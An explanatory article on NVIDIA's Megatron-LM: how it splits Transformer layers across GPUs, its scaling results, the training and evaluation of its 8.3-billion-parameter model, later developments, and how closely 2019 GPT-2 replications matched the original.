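The intermediate results of each layer, called activations, also take up memory. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, a batch of 32 sequences produces about 60 GB of activations, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues. Recomputing most of them when needed cuts this to about 8 GB but adds about a third more computation. Shoeybi and colleagues also recomputed activations, but this does not reduce the 133 GB.

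Adding GPUs in data parallelism doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, because every GPU still holds the whole model and the GPUs only add up their gradients after each batch. NVIDIA's 512 GPUs had about 16,000 GB in total, but each one would have needed 133 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that data parallelism on 32 GB GPUs runs out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, so even GPT-2 is too large.

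### Splitting the feed-forward block

A Transformer layer gathers information in its attention block and processes it in its feed-forward block. The feed-forward block multiplies a position's list of numbers, x, by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix B:

y = GeLU(xA)

z = yB

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, matrix A turns 3,072 numbers into 12,288, and matrix B turns those back into 3,072. Each of the model's 72 layers has its own A and B, which together have about 75 million parameters.

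NVIDIA could divide A between two GPUs in two ways, and a small example shows why it chose one of them. Let x = (1, 2), let A have the rows (3, 0) and (−1, 1), and let B have the rows (−1, 2) and (1, −1). A single GPU computes xA = (1, 2), then y = (0.84, 1.95), and then z = (1.11, −0.27).

Suppose first that each GPU takes one row of A and the matching number from x. The first GPU computes 1 × (3, 0) = (3, 0), and the second computes 2 × (−1, 1) = (−2, 2). These are only parts of a sum. If each GPU applied GeLU to its own part, the first entries would be 3.00 and −0.05, which add up to 2.95 where the right answer is 0.84. The reason is that GeLU is not linear:

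GeLU(a + b) ≠ GeLU(a) + GeLU(b)

The GPUs would therefore have to stop and add their parts together before applying GeLU.

Now suppose that each GPU takes one column of A and a full copy of x.

- The first GPU has the column (3, −1). It computes 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 and applies GeLU to get 0.84.
- The second has the column (0, 1). It computes 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and applies GeLU to get 1.95.

Each GPU now has a finished entry of y, and nothing has passed between them. If the first GPU also holds the first row of B, and the second GPU the second row, they can carry straight on:

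- The first computes 0.84 × (−1, 2) = (−0.84, 1.68).
- The second computes 1.95 × (1, −1) = (1.95, −1.95).

The two sum to (1.11, −0.27), which is the single GPU's answer. Splitting A by columns and B by rows therefore needs only one addition across GPUs, at the end of the block. An all-reduce does this by adding the arrays held by several processors and giving each processor the total.

Training also runs backwards through the network to find the gradients, and this takes a second all-reduce. Both GPUs received the same x, so its effect on the error is the sum of its effects through each GPU's part of the block. Shoeybi and colleagues implemented the two all-reduces with a pair of short functions in PyTorch, a neural network library. One function does an all-reduce only on the way forward, and the other only on the way back.

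### Attention, the vocabulary and the small operations

Attention is easier to divide because each layer's attention heads already work separately. NVIDIA gave every GPU a few whole heads. As in the feed-forward block, it split the first matrices (query, key and value) by columns and the output matrix, which combines the heads' results, by rows. Attention therefore also needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass.

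Attention heads divide evenly among GPUs only if the number of heads is a multiple of the number of GPUs. The largest GPT-2 has 25 heads, which do not divide evenly among two, four or eight GPUs. NVIDIA's models have 16, 20, 24 or 32 heads.

The vocabulary table is more complicated to divide. NVIDIA padded GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 51,200 so that each of eight GPUs gets 6,400, a size that its chips process efficiently. At the input, the model looks up the numbers for each token in the table, and an all-reduce combines the results because each GPU has only part of the table. At the output, the model uses the same table to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

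Collecting all those scores on each GPU would be very expensive. For 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens there are 8 × 1,024 × 51,200, or about 419 million. But training needs only the loss at each position, which is

loss = log(sum of e^score over the vocabulary) − score of the correct token

Each GPU can add up e^score over its own 6,400 vocabulary tokens. The GPUs then exchange those partial sums and the score of the correct token, which takes a few numbers per position instead of 51,200. Shoeybi and colleagues call this fusing the output layer with the loss.

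Megatron-LM leaves some operations undivided. Layer normalization, dropout and the addition of a block's input to its output need little arithmetic, so every GPU in the group repeats them on the full data, which is faster than having one GPU do the work and send out the result. Dropout switches off values at random, and the GPUs must switch off the same values where they repeat the same work but different ones inside the divided blocks. The team therefore gave each GPU two random number generators, one with a shared starting value for the repeated work and one with its own starting value for the divided blocks.

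### How much the GPUs have to send

Each layer needs two all-reduces on the way forward and two on the way back, or 288 for the 72 layers. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, give the amount of data. With t GPUs, b sequences of s tokens and h numbers per token, each GPU sends this many numbers per layer:

8 × b × s × h × (t − 1) / t

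For eight GPUs and 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 176 million numbers per layer. For the whole model, a single update involves 12.7 billion numbers, or 25 GB in 16-bit format.

This was practical because the eight GPUs were in the same server. NVIDIA's DGX-2H servers have 16 V100s each, with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second between GPUs inside a server and 100 GB per second between servers.

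To use more than eight GPUs, the team combined tensor parallelism with data parallelism. Each group of eight GPUs held one copy of the model, and 64 groups worked on different training examples. After each batch, a GPU had to sum gradients only with the 63 others that held the same eighth of the model, which by the same estimate takes about 4 GB of traffic per GPU. Only this lighter traffic crossed between servers, while the heavier traffic within each group stayed on the fast links.

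### The scaling test

Shoeybi and colleagues then measured how much the extra communication slowed training. They built four models, each with roughly 1 billion parameters per GPU, and ran each first as a single copy and then as 64 copies at once.

| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Heads | GPUs for one copy | GPUs for 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 40 | 1,536 | 16 | 1 | 64 |
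| 2.5 billion | 54 | 1,920 | 20 | 2 | 128 |
| 4.2 billion | 64 | 2,304 | 24 | 4 | 256 |
| 8.3 billion | 72 | 3,072 | 32 | 8 | 512 |

The smallest model fits on one GPU and serves as the baseline. It ran at 39 teraFLOPs (trillion operations) per second, 30% of the chip's theoretical peak. With perfect scaling, every GPU in the larger tests would match that speed. On eight GPUs, the 8.3-billion-parameter model reached 77% of the baseline speed per GPU.

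The paper gives two efficiency figures for 512 GPUs, 76% in the abstract and 74% in the section on scaling. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, the project's web page, also has both. The higher figure matches the reported total speed of 15.1 petaFLOPs (thousand trillion operations) per second, which is 76% of the 20.0 petaFLOPs that 512 GPUs would reach at 39 teraFLOPs each. Neither source explains the difference, but it may come from the number of attention heads. In a separate test on eight GPUs, efficiency was 77% with 32 heads, 80% with 24 and 82% with 16, and the model that NVIDIA later trained has 24. With either figure, each GPU lost about a quarter of its speed, and the group could train a model seven times as large.

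This is a good result for a model that does not fit on one GPU, but tensor parallelism is an inefficient way to speed up one that does. When the team split the 1.2-billion-parameter model without changing the batch size, two GPUs were 1.64 times as fast as one, four were 2.34 times as fast, and eight were only 2.98 times as fast. Each GPU had less arithmetic to do between all-reduces, so communication took up a larger share of the time.

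### What earlier systems could already do

In November 2018, Google researchers had published two ways to divide a large model. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used pipeline parallelism, which puts whole layers on different processors. The first processor might hold layers 1 to 9, the second layers 10 to 18, and so on. This needs little communication because processors exchange data only where one group of layers ends and the next begins.

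Its weakness is idle time. The last processor has nothing to do until the first ones have finished, so GPipe cuts each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. With K processors and M micro-batches, the idle share of the time is roughly

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

Eight processors are idle 47% of the time with 8 micro-batches and 18% with 32. Huang and colleagues found the loss negligible once micro-batches outnumbered processors by at least four to one, partly because processors can do some of their recomputation while they wait. NVIDIA could not have met that condition with the same arrangement of GPUs, because its batch of 512 sequences was split among 64 copies of the model, leaving each copy 8 sequences and so at most 8 micro-batches. Tensor parallelism avoids this idle time because all eight GPUs work on the same layer at once.

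The other Google system, *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018), had already used NVIDIA's main idea. It is a programming language in which the user names each dimension of the data and chooses which ones to split across processors. For the Transformer, its developers split the vocabulary, the inner layer of the feed-forward block and the attention heads, as NVIDIA later did. They trained a 4.9-billion-parameter language model in 13 hours on 512 second-generation TPU cores, and their largest models ran at more than half of the hardware's peak speed.

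NVIDIA acknowledged that its method was "conceptually similar to Mesh-TensorFlow", but Megatron-LM was more convenient. Mesh-TensorFlow users had to rewrite their model in a new language and compile it, while Megatron-LM needed only a few extra operations in an existing PyTorch program. Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that, in exchange for this simplicity, Megatron-LM supported only a limited set of models and operations. That hardly mattered to anyone who wanted a bigger GPT-2. NVIDIA also published the code, and because it sold GPUs, it stood to gain if other people trained large models.

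### The limit of one server

Shoeybi and colleagues expected their method to stop working above about 16 billion parameters, because a larger model would need more memory than the 16 GPUs in one server have. They suggested combining tensor and pipeline parallelism for larger models.

The Microsoft team used Megatron-LM to run a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers. Each V100 reached about 5 teraFLOPs per second, less than 5% of its peak, because the all-reduces in every layer had to use the slower links between the servers.

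Their own system, ZeRO, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplication. Each GPU still processes its own training examples, but it permanently stores only a share of Adam's averages, the 32-bit parameters and the gradients. With 64 GPUs, this would reduce the memory an 8.3-billion-parameter model needs on each GPU from 133 GB to about 18 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues could train models of up to 13 billion parameters this way without dividing any layers, so researchers don't have to adapt their models. For larger models, they combined ZeRO with tensor parallelism. Turing-NLG, the 17-billion-parameter model that Microsoft presented in 2020, used both Megatron and ZeRO, and each team credits the model to its own system.

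In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues combined the methods as the first Megatron paper had suggested, using tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism to add more copies of the model. They also reduced the pipeline's idle time by giving each GPU several short runs of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10, instead of a single run such as layers 1 to 4. This raised the speed by up to 10% but required more communication.

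On 3,072 of NVIDIA's newer A100 GPUs, a model with 1 trillion parameters ran at 502 petaFLOPs per second, 33 times the total speed of the 2019 experiment. Each copy of the model used 512 GPUs, as many as that whole experiment. The GPUs ran at 52% of their peak speed. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron*, the company ran only a few hundred training steps to measure the speed and estimated that a complete run would take 84 days.

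Narayanan and colleagues also compared their system with ZeRO on a model of about 175 billion parameters. On 384 GPUs the two were nearly equal, with Megatron reaching 153 teraFLOPs per second per GPU and ZeRO 144. On 1,536 GPUs, with the same batch size, Megatron reached 141 and ZeRO only 44. But they ran ZeRO without tensor parallelism, and acknowledged that adding it might help. Microsoft had likewise put Megatron at a disadvantage by testing it across two servers, a setup its developers had never recommended.

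### Megatron in 2025 and 2026

Megatron is still in active development. NVIDIA moved its main functions into a library, Megatron Core, which other developers can build into their own training software. The library's first version came out in May 2023 and version 0.20.1 on 19 November 2026, according to the release list in *megatron-core 0.20.1* (2026). NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* says that all development has taken place in public since December 2025. It also reports that 6,144 H100 GPUs ran at up to 48% of their peak in a benchmark of a 462-billion-parameter model.

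NVIDIA says the software is used "across academia and industry". The company has an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports it. Project notes from mid-2024, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, list Colossal-AI and Hugging Face's Accelerate among the training frameworks built on Megatron-LM. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced support for K-EXAONE-2, a 750-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, on the day of its release.

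The main change since 2019 is that many of the largest models are now mixtures of experts, in which a layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by NVIDIA, explains that the 2019 method suits these models badly because the experts' matrices are already small, and splitting them leaves pieces too small to keep a GPU busy. Putting whole experts on different GPUs and sending the tokens to them works better, although this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time without further optimization.

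Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism alongside other methods. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) used Megatron to train a model on 512 H100 GPUs, the same number as in 2019. It combined 4-way tensor parallelism with 32-way division of the experts and 8-way division of long texts, which ran to 262,144 tokens, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2. Researchers are also still developing tensor parallelism. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a November paper on training trillion-parameter models at more than 10,000 petaFLOPs per second, is implemented in Megatron Core.

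## Megatron-LM: training the 8.3-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA reported two versions of its 8.3-billion-parameter model in late summer 2019. The first, announced on 13 August, overfitted a dataset about the size of OpenAI's WebText and was only slightly better than GPT-2 at predicting Wikipedia text. For the second, NVIDIA used nearly five times as much text and set records on both WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. NVIDIA presented the records as evidence that larger language models perform better, although the second version improved on the first without being any larger.

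### The August version

For the first version, NVIDIA collected its training data using OpenAI's method for WebText. The team used the public OpenWebText code by jcpeterson and eukaryote31 to gather pages that Reddit users had linked to up to October 2018, as Shoeybi and colleagues explained in their early notes on the software. NVIDIA later rewrote its project page, but *Megatron Unleashed* (2019), a summary published on 13 August by the hardware seller Exxact, preserves some of the original details. The team removed Wikipedia, non-English pages and near-duplicates, leaving 8.1 million web addresses and 37 GB of text. It held back 5% for validation and trained models of 345 million, 775 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters.

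NVIDIA announced that its largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 17.41 on WikiText-103 but began to overfit after about six passes through the training data. An overfitted model has started to memorize its training text, so its predictions keep improving on that text but get worse on new text. NVIDIA stopped the run early and suggested using larger datasets to address the problem.

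NVIDIA compared its model's score of 17.41 with the 18.3 scored by Transformer-XL, an earlier record holder. But GPT-2 had already scored 17.48. NVIDIA's model had more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained on a similar amount of similar text, yet it improved on GPT-2's score by only 0.07 points, and a small difference in scoring could produce a larger gap than that.

OpenAI's researchers soon published a rule that helps explain this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they trained many models of different sizes and found that the penalty for having too little data depends on

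N^0.74 / D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the dataset. A model eight times as large therefore needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. NVIDIA's model was 5.3 times the size of GPT-2, and 5.3^0.74 is about 3.5, so it needed roughly 140 GB to be no more prone to overfitting than GPT-2 was with 40 GB. It had 37 GB in August.

### The September version

On 5 September NVIDIA updated its project page with results from a 174 GB dataset. The text came from Wikipedia, OpenWebText, CC-Stories (story-like pages from Common Crawl) and the Grover team's RealNews. The team removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, repaired garbled characters and filtered out near-duplicates more strictly than before.

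| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 37 GB | 174 GB |
| Documents | about 8.1 million | about 40 million |
| Wikipedia | removed | included, without WikiText's test articles |
| Near-duplicates | removed above 0.9 similarity | removed above 0.7 similarity |
| Held back for validation | 5% | about 3% |
| Overfitting in the 8.3-billion-parameter model | after about six passes | none reported in 4.4 passes |
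| WikiText-103 perplexity of that model | 17.41 | 10.81 |

Shoeybi and colleagues trained three models on the new data, with 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. Each was trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 157 billion tokens in total. One pass through the data took 68,507 steps, so each model's training made about 4.4 passes. At OpenWebText's average of 4.4 bytes per token, six passes through the August training set would have been about 48 billion tokens. The new dataset let the team train on about three times as much text while repeating it less.

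The largest model had 72 layers and was trained on 512 V100 GPUs. Each pass through the training data took about 2.1 days and the whole run took 9.2 days, which Shoeybi and colleagues rounded to ten in a talk in March 2020. The model's validation perplexity reached 9.27 and was still falling when the run ended.

NVIDIA also published the kind of training settings that OpenAI had withheld. For all three models, the learning rate rose to 0.00015 over the first 3,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a minimum of 0.00001. Dropout set 10% of the values to zero. The team multiplied some starting weights by 1/√(2N), where N is the number of layers, which is 1/12 for the 72-layer model. This is probably OpenAI's rule in different notation, since each Transformer layer contains two of the residual layers that OpenAI counted.

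### Scoring the models

The table lists the September scores from the Megatron paper, along with OpenAI's scores for two of its own models. The project page's figures for NVIDIA's two smaller models differ from these by about one point at most.

| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 355 million parameters | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| NVIDIA, 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% |
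| NVIDIA, 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 26.37 | 55.48% with a stop-word filter |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 17.48 | 63.24% with the filter, 52.66% without |
| Best earlier result | 15.79 | 63.24% |

**Perplexity per word.** WikiText-103's test set has 245,566 words by its own count, but GPT-2's tokenizer splits the text into 270,329 tokens. NVIDIA added up the loss over the tokens and divided by the number of words:

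perplexity = exp(total loss over 270,329 tokens / 245,566 words)

A perplexity of 10.81 corresponds to a total loss of about 584,600 divided by the number of words. Dividing by the number of tokens instead would have given exp(584,600 / 270,329), or 8.7, about two points lower for the same model. NVIDIA was right to use the word count for comparison, because OpenAI and earlier record holders had used it too.

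The test set is much longer than the 1,024 tokens the model can read at once, so NVIDIA used overlapping windows, moving forward 32 tokens at a time. After the first window, it needed to score only the 32 new tokens in each window, all of which had at least 992 tokens before them. If the text were cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, the model would have to predict the first tokens of every block with almost no context.

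Overlapping the evaluation windows can change a perplexity score a lot. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 scores 19.64 on WikiText2 with separate blocks and 16.53, or 16% lower, when the window moves forward 512 tokens at a time. The GPT-2 paper does not describe how OpenAI handled this. OpenAI's published score for that model, 19.93, is close to the result with separate blocks, so OpenAI may not have overlapped its windows. But the match could be a coincidence, because Hugging Face divided by the number of tokens, not words.

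In August, NVIDIA counted a LAMBADA answer as correct if the model predicted the last token of the passage. When the tokenizer splits the last word in two, the model is given the first part of the answer. Suppose a model gets the first token right 60% of the time and, given that token, the second one 95% of the time. It would score 95% under the August rule, although it predicts the whole word only 57% of the time. From September, NVIDIA required every token of the word to be correct and used the original LAMBADA text instead of a processed version. It did not use OpenAI's stop-word filter.

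**Overlap with the training data.** NVIDIA removed WikiText's test articles from its training data, then searched the remaining text for each eight-word sequence in the test set. About 10% of the sequences appeared there, close to the 9% that the test set shares with WikiText-103's own training set. Much of this overlap is incidental. Radford and colleagues found that such matches included many common phrases, as well as paragraphs that Wikipedia's editors had reused in several articles about Korean War battles.

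The check is good evidence that the model had not simply memorized the test articles, but NVIDIA still had an advantage over OpenAI. Its model was trained on millions of words in Wikipedia's style and format. OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from WebText, so WebText contained only 2.4% of the same sequences. Models trained on WikiText-103 had the same advantage as NVIDIA's, so the comparison with them is fairer.

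### How much of the gain came from size

The three September models were trained on the same data for the same number of steps and scored the same way, so the comparison among them is fair. Larger models did better on both tests. Going from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowered WikiText perplexity by a third and raised LAMBADA accuracy by almost 17 points. Going from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion lowered perplexity by another 15% and added almost 5 points of accuracy. Shoeybi and colleagues saw the same trend in a separate set of chatbots trained on Reddit conversations. Their perplexity fell with every increase in size, from 23.14 at 117 million parameters to 13.24 at 8.3 billion.

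The shared settings may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Smaller models usually train best at higher learning rates, so 0.00015 may have been too low for the 355-million-parameter model. OpenAI tuned the rate separately for each size. Larger models also use more computation per step, so comparing models after the same number of steps does not show whether a fixed amount of computation is better used to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer.

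The comparison with GPT-2 is much less clear. NVIDIA's smallest September model scored a perplexity of 19.31 on WikiText-103, seven points better than the 26.37 of OpenAI's model of the same size. The gap could come from the added Wikipedia text, the rest of the new data, the length of training or the overlapping windows, but not from model size.

NVIDIA did not train a September model of exactly GPT-2's full size, but a straight line between its two smaller models, with both size and perplexity on logarithmic scales, gives a perplexity of about 14 at 1.5 billion parameters. By this estimate, NVIDIA's data, training and scoring account for the drop from GPT-2's 17.48 to 14, and extra size accounts for the drop from 14 to 10.81, about half of the total improvement. If OpenAI did score separate blocks, overlapping windows might account for most of the other half, because a 16% reduction would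 bring 17.48 down to 14.7.

On LAMBADA, the difference in scoring put NVIDIA at a disadvantage, because GPT-2 reached its 63.24% only with the stop-word filter. NVIDIA's 2.5-billion-parameter model scored lower, at 61.73%, despite being larger and trained on more data. Compared with GPT-2's unfiltered score, the 2.5-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead and the 8.3-billion-parameter model about 14. NVIDIA wrote that both had surpassed GPT-2 on LAMBADA, which is true only when they are compared with GPT-2's unfiltered score.

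The two versions of the 8.3-billion-parameter model are the best evidence that the larger model could use its extra parameters only when it had enough training text. Between August and September, its WikiText perplexity fell from 17.41 to 10.81 with no increase in parameters. Some of that drop came from adding Wikipedia to the training data, and some may have come from a change in scoring, since NVIDIA described its overlapping windows only in the later version of the page. But the August model overfitted, while the September model was still improving at the end of a much longer run.

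In NVIDIA's *GPT Results*, a later 5-billion-parameter model trained on newer A100 GPUs scores 68.93% on LAMBADA, more than two points above the 8.3-billion-parameter model. The scoring rules may differ, so the exact gap means little.

### What NVIDIA released

NVIDIA published the code on the day of the August announcement, according to VentureBeat. The code included scripts for training the models, generating text and running the WikiText and LAMBADA tests. NVIDIA did not host the training data but explained how to collect and clean it.

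A later version of Shoeybi and colleagues' notes includes GPT-2-style weights only for a 345-million-parameter model, not for the 2.5-billion- or 8.3-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA's *Megatron GPT2 345M* lists the same four sources of training text as for the September models. When NVIDIA announced its model, OpenAI had already released a GPT-2 as large as NVIDIA's public one, so the download gave people little they did not already have.

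NVIDIA released its training code but not its large models, whereas OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2's weights but not the training code or settings. A well-funded laboratory could learn more from NVIDIA's release, because it could train its own model and then a larger one, while someone with a single GPU could do more with OpenAI's. NVIDIA's project page does not discuss misuse, so there is no sign there that the company withheld the large models for safety.

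### Larger models within months

In October 2019, Google released T5, which has 11 billion parameters and is larger than NVIDIA's model. T5 differs from GPT-2 in design, with one part of the network reading the input in both directions and another writing the output, so users can present translation, summarization and classification in the same form. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports scores for T5 on these kinds of tasks but none on WikiText or LAMBADA, so its results cannot be compared directly with NVIDIA's.

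The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 90.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and 88.9 on the harder SuperGLUE, where the previous best was 84.6. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, its answers matched the reference exactly 91.26% of the time. Google also trained four smaller versions, each roughly four times the size of the one before. The smallest, with 60 million parameters, scored 77.4 on GLUE, and the others scored 82.7, 86.4 and 88.5. The last increase in size, to 11 billion parameters, added 1.8 points.

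Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). It was a much closer successor to NVIDIA's model and generates text in the same way. It has 78 layers and represents each token with 4,256 numbers. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, the team used Megatron to split each copy of the model across four V100s, and kept NVIDIA's number of steps, batch size, peak learning rate and type of data so that the results would be comparable. Microsoft offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics and did not release the weights.

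With twice as many parameters, Turing-NLG improved the WikiText perplexity from 10.81 to 10.21 and LAMBADA accuracy from 66.51% to 67.98%, according to *bigger is better*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI site. Together with NVIDIA's three models, it gives a series of four sizes with nearly the same training:

| Increase in parameters | Fall in WikiText perplexity per doubling of size |
|---|---|
| 355 million to 2.5 billion | 14% |
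| 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion | 9% |
| 8.3 billion to 17 billion | 5% |

The gains probably shrank partly because the amount of training stayed the same. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports diminishing returns from increasing a model's size without increasing its data. Microsoft had kept NVIDIA's training plan for a fair comparison, but a model twice as large would probably have benefited from more text.

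Rajbhandari and colleagues still described Turing-NLG as the world's largest model on 12 May 2020. Later that month OpenAI presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored 76.2% on LAMBADA.

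## How close the copies came to GPT-2

Of the models that other groups trained in 2019, only OpenGPT-2, Brown University's copy, can reasonably be called a reproduction of GPT-2. Leahy's copy scored much worse than GPT-2, NVIDIA's model was far larger, and the other groups published no scores that would show whether their models matched it.

### Same design, same scores, same text

A copy can match GPT-2 in its design, its scores, or the quality of its text. The design was easy to match because OpenAI's public code specified it. Leahy and the Brown students built GPT-2's network at full size, and Zhang built it with a Chinese vocabulary. Grover has the same layers but was trained on articles divided into fields. AI21 changed the task, Salesforce changed much of the network, and NVIDIA made it five times as large. A matching design guarantees very little, since Leahy's model still predicted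 text worse than the smallest GPT-2.

OpenGPT-2 is the only copy that also came close to GPT-2's scores, though its perplexities were slightly worse on most datasets. NVIDIA's model beat GPT-2 on WikiText-103, but it had more parameters and its training data included Wikipedia.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens seen | Optimizer | Tests reported | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
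| GPT-2 | 1.56 billion | WebText, 40 GB | undisclosed | undisclosed | WikiText, LAMBADA, Penn Treebank and others | public, November 2019 |
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | RealNews, 120 GB | 419 billion | Adafactor | perplexity on April 2019 news, reader ratings, detection | on application, then public in September 2019 |
| Leahy's model | 1.5 billion | his own version of WebText | unknown | Adafactor | perplexity on WikiText2, LAMBADA and Penn Treebank | public after GPT-2's release |
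| OpenGPT-2 | 1.5 billion | OpenWebTextCorpus, 40 GB | 419 billion, if as for Grover | Adafactor, if as for Grover | perplexity on four datasets, including WikiText2 and WikiText-103 | public, August 2019 |
| HAIM | 345 million, later 1.5 billion | OpenWebText, 40 GB | unknown | unknown | none known | demonstration only |
| CTRL | 1.63 billion | mixed sources, 140 GB | about 419 billion | Adagrad | samples, no WikiText or LAMBADA | public, September 2019 |
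| GPT2-ML | 1.5 billion | Chinese text, 15 GB | about 52 billion | unknown | none | public, November 2019 |
| NVIDIA's model | 8.3 billion | mixed sources, 174 GB | 157 billion | Adam | WikiText-103 perplexity, LAMBADA accuracy | withheld |

The table can't be used to rank the copies because no two were given the same tests under the same rules. On LAMBADA, Leahy reported perplexity, while NVIDIA reported accuracy and required the model to predict every token of the last word correctly. Leahy and the Brown students both used WikiText2, but Leahy had OpenAI's help with scoring and the Brown students did not.

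### One set of weights, four scores

Anyone can download the weights of the smallest GPT-2 and test them, and the model's reported perplexity varies widely with the test rules. OpenAI's paper reports 37.50 on WikiText-103 and 29.41 on WikiText2, although the two datasets share the same test articles and differ mainly in how they treat rare words. *Information Value* (2023), a study of how predictable people's sentences are, reports 25.62 on WikiText for the same model. A July 2025 test that let the model read only 512 tokens at a time gave 42.5.

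The scores are 17 points apart, and the model is identical in every case. One rule could account for a large part of this. If the 25.62 is an average over tokens, it can be converted to an average over words with NVIDIA's counts for the WikiText-103 test set, 270,329 tokens and 245,566 words:

25.62^(270,329 / 245,566) ≈ 35.5

Perplexity also depends on how much context the model sees. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (2023) rescored GPT-2 without overlapping windows and got higher perplexities than OpenAI had published. That suggests OpenAI overlapped its windows, but its published score for the 774-million-parameter model looks more like a result without overlap. Differences in cleaning the test texts could also explain the higher perplexities, so it is still unclear whether OpenAI used overlapping windows.

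The remedy is to run the original and the copy through the same program. Until November 2019 only OpenAI could do that with the largest model, so the Brown students had to compare their results with numbers in a paper. *Training Optimus Prime, M.D* (2019), a paper from that August on generating questions for medical exams, complained that outsiders could not verify the full GPT-2's performance. After OpenAI published the weights, anybody could have scored the two models side by side, but nobody seems to have published such a test for OpenGPT-2, and by then few people had a reason to care how good the copy was.

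### How well the copies wrote

The best outside opinion on OpenGPT-2's writing comes from Gwern, in *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, an account of training GPT-2 models on verse. Gwern had also worked with OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, and thought OpenGPT-2's samples were good, "if perhaps not quite as good" as the original's. He called the performance of Leahy's model substantially worse. Both judgements are consistent with the perplexities.

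This is one experienced user's impression, and Gwern describes no blind comparison. Researchers at Cornell University evaluated OpenAI's own models more systematically by asking people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text at several model sizes. A similar survey that included OpenGPT-2 would have tested the claim of equal quality much better than the single essay about recycling that its makers published. The Grover team asked people to rate Grover's articles, but compared them with human writing rather than with GPT-2's.

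OpenGPT-2 has the same design as GPT-2 and nearly the same scores. The quality of its text is probably close to GPT-2's too, though this is the least well supported of the three claims.

### How long OpenAI trained

Most later replicators chose the 124-million-parameter model, which is cheap to train and easy to compare with OpenAI's weights. In the spring of 2020, a 17-year-old trained one on 128 third-generation TPU cores. He had wanted to copy the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Google had lent him the cores for only a week, which was too short. A run of 100,000 steps took about 20 hours. He reported a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model, which had trained for eight times as many steps.

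Both figures in that comparison are questionable. Published baselines for a popular open-source training program give OpenAI's small model a loss of 3.12 on held-out OpenWebText, a perplexity of 22.6. The model reaches about 17.3 only after further training on OpenWebText. The student's copy was slightly ahead of the original if the first figure is used. He had also built his own tokenizer, so his perplexity per token is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

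The "eight times" assumes that OpenAI trained for 800,000 steps, a figure that is not in the GPT-2 paper. Grover-Mega and CTRL were both trained for 800,000 steps, so the figure may have come from one of them. At GPT-2's batch size, it would mean 419 billion tokens, or about 42 passes through WebText. The undated model card *gpt2-124m-fineweb* gives roughly 100 billion tokens for OpenAI's small model. The total for the largest model can be roughly estimated from Grover-Mega, which took two weeks on 256 cores to train on its 419 billion tokens. If OpenAI used the same number of cores for seven days, as Karpathy later said, and trained at the same speed, GPT-2 saw about 210 billion.

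It is well established that longer training lowers perplexity, regardless of what OpenAI did. *Backpack Language Models* (2023) includes an ordinary small Transformer trained on OpenWebText for 100,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. Its perplexity on held-out text was 20.2, close to the student's 21. Longer runs on the same corpus with the open-source program reach about 17.3.

The student's runs with Adafactor ended about 5 points of perplexity worse than those with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and he suspected that the lack of momentum was one reason. Leahy's code also left out momentum, but that gap is far too small to explain how badly Leahy's model scored.

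### Runs that crashed

Many training runs crashed before Stanford CRFM (2021), a university center for research on large models, completed ten copies of GPT-2 for a project called Mistral. Five copies had 124 million parameters and five had 355 million. The crashes happened at different points in training and more often at the larger size. The center trained each of the ten copies on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps, starting from different random values, so that researchers could study how much chance affects a model.

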